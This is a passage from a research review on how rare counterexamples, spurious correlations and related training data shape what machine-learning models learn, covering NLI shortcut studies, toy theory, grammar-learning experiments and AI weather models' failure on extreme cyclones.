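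Tu and colleagues fine-tuned several models on MNLI and tested them on HANS. They also fine-tuned models on QQP, a set of 364,000 pairs of questions from Quora, and tested them on PAWS. The task in both sets is to decide whether two questions mean the same thing, and the shortcut is to answer yes whenever both contain the same words. The shortcut fails on PAWS pairs such as "Are all dogs smart or can some be dumb?" and "Are all dogs dumb or can some be smart?"

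Tu and colleagues tested two sizes of BERT, an early pretrained language model, and two of RoBERTa, which has the same architecture but was pretrained on ten times as much text. For comparison, they trained a BERT from random weights. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Model | MNLI | HANS | QQP | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, no pretraining | 67.9 | 49.9 | 83.0 | 40.6 |
| BERT-base | 84.5 | 62.5 | 90.8 | 36.1 |
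| BERT-large | 86.2 | 71.4 | 91.3 | 40.1 |
| RoBERTa-base | 87.4 | 74.1 | 91.5 | 42.6 |
| RoBERTa-large | 89.1 | 77.1 | 89.0 | 39.5 |

Pretraining raised accuracy on HANS by 13 to 27 percentage points but made little difference on PAWS.

A model can score near 50% on HANS without guessing. *UNMASK* (2026) reports 52.4% for a BERT with standard fine-tuning. The model applied the shortcut almost everywhere, so it got more than 97% of the entailment pairs right but only between 1% and 10% of each kind of non-entailment pair.

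### What happens when the counterexamples are gone

Tu and colleagues suspected that these models were learning from counterexamples in MNLI, the fine-tuning data, rather than relying only on a knowledge of grammar from pretraining. MNLI has 727 non-entailment pairs, about 0.2% of the data, in which every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise.

To test this, they ranked the non-entailment pairs by the percentage of hypothesis words that also occur in the premise, and removed more and more of them, starting with the highest. Once they had removed 6.4% of the training data, most of the pretrained models scored close to chance on HANS, no better than models without pretraining. RoBERTa-large did slightly better. Removing the same number of pairs at random had no such effect.

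But 6.4% of MNLI is about 25,000 pairs, so most of what they removed had only partial overlap, and the result doesn't show how much the 727 pairs contributed on their own. A smaller experiment on QQP comes closer to isolating such pairs. Training BERT on QQP together with related datasets had raised its accuracy on PAWS to 45.9%. When Tu and colleagues removed 228 QQP pairs with full overlap but different meanings, accuracy fell to 38.2%, compared with 44.3% when they removed 228 random pairs. Accuracy on QQP itself was 91.3% in all three cases, so testing on QQP alone would have missed the difference.

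The models also did best on the kind of counterexample that was most common in training. HANS has three kinds of pair. In the first, lexical overlap, the hypothesis uses words from anywhere in the premise. In the second, the hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise, such as "The managers heard the secretary" from "The managers heard the secretary resigned". In the third, it is a complete grammatical unit of the premise. About 85% of the 727 training counterexamples are of the first kind, and BERT-base reached 75.8% on it, compared with 52.7% on the second and 59.1% on the third. This comparison is only suggestive, because the kinds may also differ in difficulty. Together with the removal experiments, it supports the conclusion of Tu and colleagues that pretraining lets these models generalise from fewer examples of a pattern, but does not let them extrapolate to patterns missing from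 the fine-tuning data.

### Why counterexamples take effect late

BERT-base stopped improving on ordinary MNLI pairs after about three epochs (passes through the training data), but its accuracy on HANS rose until about the tenth. Tu and colleagues found a similar delay within MNLI. Accuracy on held-out non-entailment pairs with at least 80% overlap levelled off around epoch 10, compared with epoch 5 for all held-out pairs. The training loss on such high-overlap pairs took more than 15 epochs to get close to zero.

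The likely reason is that the shortcut quickly reduces the loss on most pairs, which shrinks their gradients, and the counterexamples have little influence until then. *On a Benefit of Mask Language Modeling* (2021) reproduces the delay in a toy model where one feature predicts the label correctly in all but a fraction ν of cases, and the remaining features are enough to predict it correctly in every case. Accuracy tends to stall during training at 1 − ν, the highest accuracy possible with the first feature alone, and the stall lasts longer when ν is smaller.

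Three or four epochs of fine-tuning are usually enough for ordinary accuracy, but most of the improvement on counterexamples comes later. Tu and colleagues scored 62.5% on HANS with BERT-base, compared with 53.8% for McCoy and colleagues, and attribute the difference to longer fine-tuning. According to *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, developers of large language models have restricted some training to one or two epochs because of concern about memorisation. The datasets for these models are far larger and may contain enough different counterexamples to make up for the fewer epochs, but the experiments on BERT can't show whether they do.

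### Why 247 pairs were not enough for PAWS

QQP also has counterexamples, 247 pairs with the same words but different meanings, yet pretraining barely helped on PAWS. These pairs make up about 0.07% of QQP, a smaller share than in MNLI, but Tu and colleagues found another reason, which is that PAWS is harder to learn than HANS. They trained models directly on 11,990 pairs from each test set and tested them on the rest. On HANS, every model soon reached 100%. On PAWS, accuracy rose slowly and reached only about 90% with all 11,990 pairs.

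HANS comes from a small number of sentence templates. Its sentences average 9.2 words, while those in PAWS average 20.7 and are more deeply nested, and models did worse on PAWS as length and nesting increased. The number or share of counterexamples needed to overturn a shortcut therefore depends on how hard the intended rule is to learn. Because the HANS templates are so easy to learn, a good score on HANS is weak evidence that a model handles grammar well in general.

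### Adding counterexamples

Min and colleagues added counterexamples to MNLI's training data to test whether BERT fails on HANS because it cannot represent the relevant grammar, or because MNLI has too few examples that require grammar it can already represent. If the second explanation is right, a few examples of one construction should also improve BERT's performance on others.

The most effective method was to take an MNLI hypothesis, swap its subject and object, and use the two versions as a non-entailment pair. For example, "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos" was the premise and "16 El Grecos contain this small collection" was the hypothesis. The researchers added 101, 405 or 1,215 such pairs to the training data. With 1,215 pairs, accuracy on the HANS pairs where overlap wrongly suggests entailment rose from 28% to 73%, while accuracy on MNLI stayed at 84%. For sentences with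 a swapped subject and object, adding 101 pairs gave 53% accuracy, and adding 405, only about 0.1% of the training data, gave 100%.

Accuracy also rose on constructions that the added pairs did not target, from 33% to 83% on sentences with relative clauses and from 41% to 89% on sentences with prepositional phrases. This suggests that BERT could already represent who did what to whom, and that the added pairs led it to use this information. But accuracy on passive sentences reached only 13%, and adding passive sentences to the training data gave an accuracy of 1%, so BERT may not represent the passive well enough for a few examples to help.

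The counterexamples had to demonstrate the right rule as well as contradict the wrong one. When Min and colleagues added pairs with shuffled words and random labels, which also break the link between word overlap and entailment, accuracy didn't improve. Even the pairs that helped made BERT less accurate where overlap does indicate entailment. This would be expected if BERT had stopped using a shortcut that was right in those cases and had learned the grammar needed to replace it only imperfectly.

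The variety of the added examples seems to matter too. McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 template-made examples like those in HANS to MNLI, increasing its size by about 8%. Accuracy on a different test of word overlap improved a lot for short sentences but only modestly for long ones. The model had probably learned something about the templates as well as the grammar. Min and colleagues tried to avoid this by building their examples from varied MNLI sentences.

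These results fit a 2021 finding by Lovering and colleagues. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) summarises the finding as showing that a feature's influence on a fine-tuned model is predicted by how easily the model can extract the feature after pretraining and how much evidence for it the fine-tuning data contain. A model that can represent a feature won't necessarily use it. *Learning Which Features Matter* (2020) notes that BERT picks up surface rules from ambiguous datasets such as MNLI even though it represents the linguistic features that would work better.

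### Why shortcuts persist when the right rule is easy

*Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) investigates why linear classifiers use a shortcut even when the intended rule is simple and always right. Its illustration is the task of telling cows from camels. An animal's shape fully determines the label, but most cows in the training data stand on grass and most camels on sand. The counterexamples are the few cows on sand and camels on grass.

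The classifier gives each photo a score, w·x + vs + b, and the sign of the score is its prediction. Here x describes the shape, s is +1 for one background and −1 for the other, and w, v and b are learned. If v is 0, the background doesn't affect the score. Under some conditions, gradient descent eventually converges to the max-margin classifier, the one with the smallest weights that put every training photo's score on the correct side of zero and at least 1 away from it.

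Nagarajan and colleagues found that the shape weights needed for this get larger as the number of training photos increases, perhaps because a larger sample includes more awkward cases. Classifying every photo by shape therefore takes larger weights than classifying only the few counterexamples by shape. It is cheaper to use the background for the majority and add just enough weight on shape to get the counterexamples right. Nagarajan and colleagues call this a geometric skew. If r is the size of the shape weights needed for the counterexamples alone, divided by the size needed for all the photos, they prove that

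1 − 2√r ≤ v ≤ 1/r − 1

With very few counterexamples, r might be 0.04, which makes v at least 0.6. Moving a cow from grass to sand then changes its score by 2v, or at least 1.2, so a photo that was on the correct side by only 1 ends up on the wrong side. With enough counterexamples to raise r to 0.9, v is at most 0.11, and the same move changes the score by at most 0.22.

Gradient descent can also rely on the background when the max-margin classifier would not, because it converges to that classifier very slowly. Nagarajan and colleagues call this effect a statistical skew. Suppose shape is a single number equal to the label (+1 or −1), and the background agrees with the label in a share p of the photos. The first update changes the weight on shape in proportion to 1 and the weight on the background in proportion to 2p − 1, which is 0.8 when p is 0.9. Later updates would reduce the background's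 relative influence, but they get smaller as the loss falls. Nagarajan and colleagues prove that this influence shrinks only like 1/ln t, where t is the training time, and more slowly the closer p is to 1. At that rate, halving the influence that remains after 1,000 steps would take a million steps.

To isolate the statistical skew in neural networks, one experiment added an artificial feature to a set of images. Each image appeared once with a feature that matched its label and once with one that did not, so the feature carried no information about the label. A second dataset repeated the matching images until they outnumbered the others ten to one. Networks trained on it relied more on the added feature, although the duplicates changed neither the geometry nor the number of counterexamples. A lower share of counterexamples was therefore enough to increase that reliance. Repeating existing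 counterexamples can reduce the statistical skew, but reducing the geometric skew requires new counterexamples.

The proofs cover linear classifiers on deliberately easy tasks. Nagarajan and colleagues stress that real tasks add other causes, such as shape features that are themselves unreliable, and that a single remedy may not address them all.

### When memorising the exceptions blocks the rule

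A network flexible enough to memorise can also keep its shortcut by memorising the counterexamples. Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024) simulated the cows and camels in *The Pitfalls of Memorization*. Each input had a core feature for the animal and a background feature on a scale five times as large. In one version, each input also included many random numbers unique to that example. The background matched the label in 90% of the training examples and half of the test examples.

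Without the random numbers, the model first learned to use the background, which gave the right answer for 90% of the training examples. It could fit the other 10% only by relying on the core feature, and ended up classifying new counterexamples correctly. With the random numbers, it could identify each exception individually and store its label. The training loss then fell to zero while the model still relied on the background, so nothing in training pushed it towards the core feature. Bayat and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a linear classifier of this kind gets every training example right but classifies almost every new input by its background.

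This need not contradict Feldman's argument that memorising rare examples can be necessary for low error, because Feldman assumes that the rest of the data cannot predict those examples' labels. In the simulation, one rule covers both the common examples and the exceptions, so a model that memorises the exceptions does not use them as evidence for that rule. Feldman also assumes that the test has the same frequencies as training. Under those conditions the shortcut would be wrong on only 10% of new examples, whereas Bayat and colleagues used a test where it was wrong on half.

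They agree that memorisation can be harmless or even essential. In a small regression experiment with noisy targets, they varied the size of the example-specific features. When the features were small, the model learned the true function and used them only to fit the remaining noise, which did little harm to its predictions on other inputs. When they were ten times larger, the model relied on them instead of learning part of the function. Whether memorisation stops a model from learning a rule seems to depend on which is easier to learn.

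BERT's accuracy on new counterexamples rose over the same epochs in which its loss on the counterexamples in MNLI fell, so it had not merely stored the training ones. Pretraining may make the rule easier to learn, because a model that already represents grammar may need smaller changes to use it than to store hundreds of exceptions separately. This is only a plausible explanation, since Tu and colleagues leave open why pretrained models don't overfit to the counterexamples.

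Bayat and colleagues also looked for the effect in real images, and found that networks had higher memorisation scores for Waterbirds photos with mismatched backgrounds, such as waterbirds on land. This is weaker evidence than the simulation, because a network that relies on the background will misclassify such photos unless it has trained on them. The photos would therefore get high scores whether or not memorisation kept the network from learning about the birds.

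### How a few examples can plant a false rule

A few training examples can give a model a new shortcut as well as move it away from an old one. Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022), in *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, added a fixed pattern, such as a small square in one corner or faint noise over the whole image, to a few training images of one class. They then added the same pattern to test images and counted how often the predicted probability of that class rose by more than 10 percentage points.

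With the strongest noise pattern, this count rose significantly after only one to three marked images among 50,000 or more. Yang and colleagues found this on all three datasets they used, and for both classes they tried on each. Small corner patterns generally had less effect than patterns spread over the image. Accuracy on ordinary images barely changed. On MNIST, it stayed between 97.6% and 98.3% across all the networks. When they put the pattern on test images from the other classes, accuracy began to fall further with about 10 to 100 marked training images.

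The researchers also tested real photographs, using a dataset of sixty kinds of object in six settings, such as autumn or water. They removed one setting from the training data, then put back ten photos of a single kind of object in that setting, which made up less than 0.02% of the data. In five of nine trials, the network became significantly more likely to mistake other objects in that setting for that kind of object. This is the same kind of error as when one training image of a cat with a yellow pixel leads a network to label everything with a yellow pixel a cat.

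A handful of examples is enough to teach the false rule here because nothing in the training data contradicts it. The pattern occurs only in the marked class, whereas the counterexamples in MNLI compete with the many pairs in which overlap does go with entailment. In a linear model that Yang and colleagues analysed, the effect appears abruptly once the share of marked examples rises above zero, provided the pattern is strong relative to the random variation in the same part of the input. A few images of other classes with the same pattern would supply the missing counterexamples, but adding them requires knowing about the pattern, which ordinary test accuracy doesn't reveal.

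Weight decay and adding random noise to the inputs both weakened the false rules without much loss of ordinary accuracy, though neither removed them entirely. Two methods for making a trained network forget particular examples were ineffective. Weight decay is an incomplete solution because it can also suppress useful one-off memories, as it did in Zhou and colleagues' experiment with rare characters.

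### Shortcuts in large language models

Current language models are far larger than BERT, and people often use them without fine-tuning them on a task at all. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, tested eight of them, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok 4.7, by deleting all the nouns from MNLI pairs. This leaves many pairs that people find hard or impossible to judge. They measured how much of each model's accuracy above chance survived:

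R = 100 × (accuracy without nouns − chance) / (normal accuracy − chance)

The seven models that answer without first reasoning kept between 36% and 70% on MNLI, but only 14% to 29% on ANLI, a dataset whose annotators wrote hypotheses to fool strong models. Model size made little difference. Grok 4.7, which reasons before it answers, kept about as much on ANLI (38%) as on MNLI (43%), but its results come from only 400 items per task.

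The models might have seen MNLI during pretraining and recognised the damaged pairs. They might also have used clues that survive the deletion, such as "not" and "never", which are common in MNLI's contradictions. To separate the two explanations, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis took sentences from Wikipedia pages written after 1 September 2026 and had two other language models write hypotheses for them. After volunteers checked the labels, 168 pairs in MNLI's style remained, along with 148 written to avoid its best-known clues.

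None of the eight models can have seen these pairs, but when the nouns were removed, they all kept more of their accuracy on the MNLI-style pairs (50% to 75%) than on the others (37% to 57%). When only nouns and verbs remained, so that words like "not" were gone, the order reversed in all seven models tested this way. These results are good evidence that the models were using the clues. On the intact pairs without clues, the models got 93% to 98% right, so they can evidently make these inferences without the shortcut. The comparison is imperfect because the pairs without clues had longer hypotheses and most pairs had only one volunteer's label.

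The study did not test word overlap or fine-tune the large models on MNLI, so it does not show how many counterexamples they would need. Overlap still seems to be a problem when training data are scarce. *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026) fine-tuned LLaMA and Qwen models on a small part of MNLI and found that stating the principle behind the task improved their accuracy on HANS. Most of the gain came from the non-entailment pairs, which the shortcut gets wrong.

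Models that process images as well as text have similar weaknesses. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested 15 of them on questions about pictures, using 124 misleading correlations, and found that even the best models often relied on these correlations. Fine-tuning on synthetic examples also helped with correlations that those examples did not include, though it lowered the models' overall performance. This transfer was broader than what Tu and colleagues saw, and closer to the spread across constructions that Min and colleagues found.

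Researchers can also correct for a known shortcut after training. Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, use a second model to rewrite each input so that the shortcut feature changes, then average the language model's predictions over the rewritten versions. Their best method performed nearly as well as models fine-tuned on data in which the shortcut no longer predicts the label. They also prove that the ideal weights for the average depend on the training distribution, and that the trained model and unlabelled test inputs are not, in general, enough to determine them.

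## How common, related examples help with rare or missing ones

The counterexamples that Min and colleagues added to MNLI also helped BERT with constructions absent from those examples. Researchers can test how far such help extends by deleting every example of one kind from the training data and retraining the model. Anything the model then gets right about that kind must come from the remaining data or from its inductive bias.

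### A construction deleted from the training data

English speakers accept "a beautiful five days in Texas", although "a" normally goes with a singular noun and numerals normally come before adjectives. Linguists call this the article-adjective-numeral-noun (AANN) construction. Misra and Mahowald (2024), in *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, used it to test whether language models learn rare grammar by memorising instances or by generalising from more common phrases.

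They trained small language models on BabyLM, a collection of about 100 million words, which is closer to the amount a person encounters than to the amount used to train a large model. BabyLM contains 2,448 AANNs, which appear in about 0.02% of its utterances. For one set of models, they deleted all the AANNs and repeated other text to keep the total amount the same.

The test used 2,027 AANNs that people had rated as clearly acceptable and that did not occur in the training text. Each had four faulty versions, one with the adjective and numeral swapped and three with the article, adjective or numeral missing. To compare phrases of different lengths, Misra and Mahowald calculated

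score = (1/n) × log(p_model / p_frequency)

where n is the number of tokens in the phrase, p_model is the probability that the model gives it after the preceding words, and p_frequency is the probability based only on how often each token occurs. If the model considers a four-token phrase 10,000 times as likely as its token frequencies suggest, the score is ln(10,000)/4, or about 2.3. A model passed an item only if the correct version scored higher than all four faulty ones.

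Models trained on the full text passed about 70% of the items, and models trained without any AANNs passed 47%. Misra and Mahowald put chance at 6.25%, which assumes that the four comparisons are independent. But all four use the same correct phrase, so a model that ranked the five versions at random would put the correct one first 20% of the time. Both scores are well above either figure. Simple models that predict each word from the previous one or three words scored 0%, so short word sequences alone cannot explain the other models' scores.

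To find out how much a model learns from the instances alone, Misra and Mahowald also replaced the AANNs in the training text with a scrambled version, such as "ninety whopping a pages". Models trained on this text passed only 37% of the equivalent test for the scrambled order, but 43% of the test for real AANNs, which they had never encountered. The rest of English helps models learn the real construction but not the scrambled one, and it helped more than about 2,400 direct examples did.

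The search for AANNs found 17 of 18 in a hand-checked sample, so it may have missed a few. To test whether missed AANNs could explain the 47%, the researchers replaced 300 AANNs with scrambled ones and left the rest in place. The models barely improved on the scrambled order, so a few hundred missed AANNs probably would not have taught them the real order.

### Which phrases helped

Misra and Mahowald then removed several kinds of related phrase from the training data, one kind at a time, along with the AANNs. They measured how much lower correct AANNs scored under these models than under models trained on data missing only the AANNs.

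| Also deleted | Example | Number | Further fall in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same word order after a determiner such as "the" | "the usual forty dollars fine" | 15,781 | almost none |
| "A few", "a couple" and similar with a plural noun | "a few plums" | 55,373 | large |
| These phrases plus plural amounts treated as singular | "6 months is a long time" | 62,744 | large |
| Enough text to make adjectives and numerals equally common after "a" or "an" | | 571,874 | large |
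| Random text, as a control | | 571,874 | small |

The phrases that mattered correspond to the construction's two oddities. "A few plums" and "6 months is a long time" are evidence that English can treat a plural amount as a single unit, which allows "a" before "five days". In BabyLM, adjectives follow "a" or "an" about 14.6 times as often as numerals do, which favours "a beautiful five days" over "a five beautiful days". This second clue is fairly shallow, because the simple word-sequence models were sensitive to it too.

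When the AANNs stayed in the training text, deleting related phrases lowered the scores much less. Misra and Mahowald also split the AANNs into two halves of 1,224, one with a wide range of words in the construction and the other with a narrow range. Models trained with the varied half gave higher scores to new AANNs. The same was true when they split by adjectives or nouns alone, but not by numerals.

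The study covers one English construction, and tests whether models recognise its form, not whether they understand it.

### Learning a rule for questions by copying statements

Related data can also determine which of two rules a model applies to unfamiliar sentences. In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) trained small language models from scratch to turn statements into questions. The correct rule moves the main clause's auxiliary verb to the front, so "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" becomes "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" This rule is called hierarchical because it depends on how the clauses are nested. A linear rule would move the first auxiliary in the sentence, producing "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?"

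Every question in the training data came from a statement like "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait", where the hierarchical and linear rules give the same answer. The test used only statements where the answers differ, so a model that follows the hierarchical rule scores 100% and one that follows the linear rule scores 0%.

The models were also trained on an easier task, repeating statements unchanged, and the choice of statements determined which rule they learned for questions. When the statements were all right-branching, with any extra clause after the main one, none of 50 training runs learned the hierarchical rule. When they were all centre-embedded, with a clause between the subject and its verb, the runs strongly favoured the hierarchical rule.

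A model copying a statement still has to predict each verb, even though it doesn't have to move any. In a centre-embedded sentence, the main verb may be any number of words away from its subject, and the clause between them has its own verb. Qin and colleagues explain that keeping track of nested clauses is more efficient here than learning a separate pattern for each distance. A model that learns to track clauses to copy statements can then use the same ability to form questions.

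They found a similar effect when the model had to put verbs into the present tense. The correct rule makes the verb agree with its subject, and the shortcut makes it agree with the nearest noun. When 5% of the training sentences were centre-embedded, most runs used the nearest noun in sentences like "The keys to the cabinet are here". As the share rose to 50%, most runs learned to use the subject, although "to the cabinet" is not an embedded clause.

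### Why variety matters as well as number

For the question task, Qin and colleagues also varied the proportions of the two kinds of copied statement. Adding 1% of right-branching statements to an otherwise centre-embedded set made models much less likely to follow the hierarchical rule. When 99% of the statements were right-branching and 1%, or 500 of the 50,000, were centre-embedded, the models consistently followed the linear rule. When those 500 were removed, accuracy rose to about 25%, the level of random guessing, which means that the models followed neither rule.

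This seems to happen because right-branching statements have so few structures that a model can memorise how to handle each one. The 500 centre-embedded statements added enough variety for the models to learn a general rule instead, but the other 99% of the examples determined which rule they learned. When the researchers gave the 500 statements fewer different structures, the models went back to memorising. A small set of examples can therefore lead a model to learn a general rule other than the one those examples illustrate.

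Qin and colleagues measured variety by counting the different syntax trees, which are diagrams of how the phrases in a sentence fit together. They kept the number of centre-embedded statements at 50,000 and changed only the number of trees. With fewer than five trees, training was stable but the models did not learn a general rule. With only one, they applied the hierarchical rule to sentences with the same or a similar structure and guessed on the rest. Between about 5 and 20 trees, their test accuracy rose and fell during training. With 50 or more, they reliably learned the rule for all the test sentences. More examples of the same structure therefore do not make up for a lack of different structures, which fits Misra and Mahowald's finding that varied AANNs gave better results.

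### Why identical data can lead to different rules

The 50 runs on each dataset differed only in their random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the training examples. All of them scored 100% on ordinary questions. On the test questions, however, runs on the same mixed data could end up following opposite rules. For example, when 10% of the copied statements were right-branching, most of the runs that settled scored near either 100% or 0%. Others never settled, and their accuracy kept changing by large amounts from one check to the next.

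The training questions fit both rules, so Qin and colleagues attribute the split to competition between the two kinds of copied statement, each of which favours a different rule. Most runs settle on the same rule when one kind dominates, but small differences at the start can decide the outcome when neither does. On the original dataset, every run first adopted the linear rule, and some switched long after their accuracy on ordinary questions had stopped improving. A single training run is therefore weak evidence of which rule models learn from a mixed dataset, and a run stopped early might not have reached the rule it would eventually settle on.

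These models had a vocabulary of only 72 words, and Qin and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply to larger models or to many tasks at once. Earlier work they review found that models pretrained on ordinary text, such as Wikipedia, tend to use the hierarchical rule after fine-tuning on the question task.

### Storms stronger than any in the training data

In the language experiments, the test sentences rearranged familiar words and clauses. Forecasting a storm stronger than any in the training data also requires predicting values outside the range the model learned from. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested whether a weather model trained on weaker storms can forecast such storms. A "gray swan" is an event that is physically possible but too rare to appear in the historical record.

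FourCastNet is a neural network that uses the current state of the global atmosphere to predict its state six hours later. Each prediction becomes the input for the next, which extends the forecast to several days. The training data covered 1979 to 2015 and came from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather based on observations and a physical model.

Sun and colleagues measured a cyclone's strength by its lowest air pressure at sea level, with lower pressure meaning a stronger storm. They deleted every global snapshot in which the pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals (hPa). This removed nearly all tropical cyclones in Categories 3 to 5, the top three on the hurricane scale, and a quarter of the training data. As a control, they deleted a random quarter instead and kept the strong storms. They also made two datasets that lacked strong storms in only one ocean basin.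 They trained five networks on each dataset and tested them on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023, all of which fell below 970 hPa in ERA5.

| Strong storms in training | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|
| All kept | follow the intensification fairly well, but somewhat too weak |
| All kept, random quarter of other data deleted | about the same |
| None anywhere in the tropics | stall near 980 hPa |
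| None in the Western Pacific | below 970 hPa for many storms in that basin |
| None in the North Atlantic | below 970 hPa for many storms in that basin |

The networks trained without strong storms therefore missed the Category 5 threshold by about 10 hPa and the storms' actual minimum by more. They forecast a moderate Category 3 storm instead of a devastating one, with no sign of the error. When a forecast started a day before the storm reached 988 hPa, the networks had some skill for the first day, but then the forecast storm intensified much more slowly. When the starting conditions already included a storm stronger than any in training, the networks forecast that it would weaken. Across 5,100 forecasts from each kind of starting point, none realistically reached the lowest pressures observed. A few fell to 970 hPa, but only because the simulation had become unstable.

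In 2023, for example, Hurricane Lee's winds increased by 85 miles per hour within a day. Almost all of the 255 forecasts by the networks trained on the full data showed the pressure falling below 970 hPa, though about a day late. In every forecast by the networks trained without strong storms, the pressure stayed above 980 hPa for all five days.

### Which other storms helped

The networks that failed had trained on many storms with pressures below 988 hPa, but only outside the tropics. Those storms get their energy mainly from contrasts between warm and cold air, while tropical cyclones are powered by heat released when water vapour condenses. Wind speeds rise markedly as pressure falls in the tropics, but at higher latitudes low pressure often occurs with weak winds. Sun and colleagues think these differences explain why training on equally low pressures did not help, since the network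 has to predict how the whole state of the atmosphere develops, not just one number.

Strong tropical cyclones in another ocean did help. For 3 of the 13 Western Pacific storms, the networks trained without strong storms from that basin did about as well as those trained on everything. They could instead have learned that strong storms occur only in certain places, because the inputs implicitly reveal location. On the other storms, the loss of skill may be due to the missing basin or to having fewer examples, since the Western Pacific accounts for about half of the strong storms. Separating these two explanations would require removing the same number of strong storms at random across all basins.

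Sun and colleagues conclude that the main reason for the failure was the lack of training examples of similar strength. A lack of physical consistency does not seem to be the cause. In a real cyclone, the pressure difference and the wind speed approximately balance each other. Even the networks trained on all the data did not reproduce this balance near the centre of the storm, yet they forecast strong storms much better. Sun and colleagues also conclude that enforcing the balance might not fix the failure.

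### Why average scores did not reveal the failure

Networks had similar average errors, globally and in the tropics, whether or not their training data included strong storms. Rare cases barely affect an average, and *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that cyclones occupy only about 0.5% of grid points in global climate simulations.

Among the more specific tests, only the one that measured the strength of the strongest storms showed a difference between the networks. They did equally well on Category 1 and 2 storms, which all of them had trained on. They also forecast the tracks of Category 5 storms about equally well, since a storm's path depends mostly on large-scale winds that are not rare.

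Later work has found similar gaps between average performance and performance in unusual conditions. *Paleoclimate Boundary Conditions as an Out-of-Sample Test for the Forced Response* (2026) tested an ocean model on the climate of 6,000 years ago and reported that lower average error during training did not guarantee better results there. *Weather Emulators at the Frontier of Heat Extremes Predictability* (2026) reports that AI models forecasting 10 to 15 days ahead beat physics-based ones on several standard measures but generally detected less of the extreme heat than the leading physics-based model.

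### Tests on newer weather models

FourCastNet dates from 2022, and Sun and colleagues only speculate that other models have the same limitation. Repeating their experiment takes a lot of computing time, because each network took about a week to train on four specialised processors. Most tests from 2026 instead use newer models as released, and the training data for those models still includes strong storms.

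Chalumeau and colleagues compared three such models on 178 tropical cyclones with the physics-based ensemble of the European weather centre ECMWF, a set of forecasts that represents the range of possible outcomes. Google DeepMind's FGN predicted the location better than the ECMWF ensemble for about 90% of the 41 storms from 2025 that they could score. But FGN and a second AI model, GenCast, underestimated the strongest winds. Both had trained first on ERA5, which also underestimates cyclone winds, and then on more recent ECMWF data with stronger winds. Their forecast intensities remained closer to those in ERA5 than to those in the newer data. Training on examples of strong storms therefore does not guarantee accurate forecasts of strength, especially if the training data understate the storms' winds.

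Other tests use events that broke a local record. In 2024, Dubai had about twice as much rain as the regional maximum in the training data. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (2026) summarises a later study by Sun and colleagues, in which two AI models, GraphCast and AIFS, forecast this rain up to eight days ahead. Sun and colleagues think the models had probably learned from similar events elsewhere, which they call "translocation". This resembles the transfer between ocean basins. Rain that breaks a local record may still be well within the range of a global training set.

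Zhang and colleagues (2026) reached a more pessimistic conclusion for three AI models, which underestimated how often records for heat, cold and wind were broken and by how much. Their errors grew with the margin by which a record was broken. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, object that this pattern does not prove a failure to extrapolate. Each model produces a single forecast, which tends towards the average of the possible outcomes. If 38°C and 42°C are equally likely, the best average forecast is 40°C, but an evaluation that includes only the days that reached 42°C will find it 2°C too low.

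They therefore tested four AI models that produce ensembles, and scored them on all days in 2022, including those without records. In two-day forecasts at the level of the old heat record, the AI models' errors were 18% to 34% lower than those of the ECMWF ensemble. Two standard deviations beyond the record, they were 55% to 62% lower. However, there were only 28 cases that extreme, and the advantage came mainly from fewer false alarms. On the extreme cases, three of the four AI models did worse than the ECMWF ensemble. Results for wind were mixed. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) likewise finds that physics-based models typically have the advantage when forecasts are scored only on extremes that occurred, while AI models generally do better when false alarms are penalised more heavily.

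These results weaken the case for a general failure on record-breaking weather, but they don't contradict the cyclone experiment, because a local record is not necessarily new to the model. The rainfall experiment in *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) is closer in design to the cyclone experiment. Its model, StormGen, was trained without the 96 storm periods that had the most extreme combinations of duration and peak intensity, including Hurricane Harvey, and still generated many storms in the excluded range. However, StormGen had to produce plausible storms after receiving a signal to generate an extreme one, whereas FourCastNet had to predict from the weather conditions that a particular storm would become extreme. Some of the excluded storms may also have combined a familiar duration with a familiar intensity.

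### What made the data related

The useful data shared the relationship that the test depended on, such as the one between a verb and a distant subject, or between pressure and wind in a tropical cyclone. Superficial similarity was a poor guide to which data would help. Deleting phrases like "the usual forty dollars fine", which has almost the same form as an AANN, made little difference, while deleting phrases like "6 months is a long time" made a large one. Copying statements determined how models formed questions, even though the two tasks are different. Cyclones in a different ocean helped with Category 5 cyclones, while storms outside the tropics did not, despite having the same low pressures.

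It is easier to recognise afterwards which related examples helped than to predict which ones will. Misra and Mahowald chose their candidate phrases from linguistic theory, but one of them did not matter. The explanation for the storms outside the tropics came after the result, and nobody has tested it by varying how similar the storms are.

Without direct examples, the language models recognised fewer AANNs, but they could still combine separate evidence about articles, adjectives and amounts. This resembles the way Zhou and colleagues' networks reused stored characters in new sums. The training data, however, had no equivalent set of pieces for the strongest cyclones, and the forecasts stayed near the familiar range.

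The AANN and cyclone tests differ too much to show that language models extrapolate and weather models do not. The AANN test only required the model to rank five phrases, while the cyclone test required it to predict pressure accurately. FourCastNet passed the less demanding test of forecasting the storms' paths, and the AANN test did not require language models to handle anything like a quantity beyond its previous range.

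## How rare situations decide which goal a reinforcement-learning agent learns

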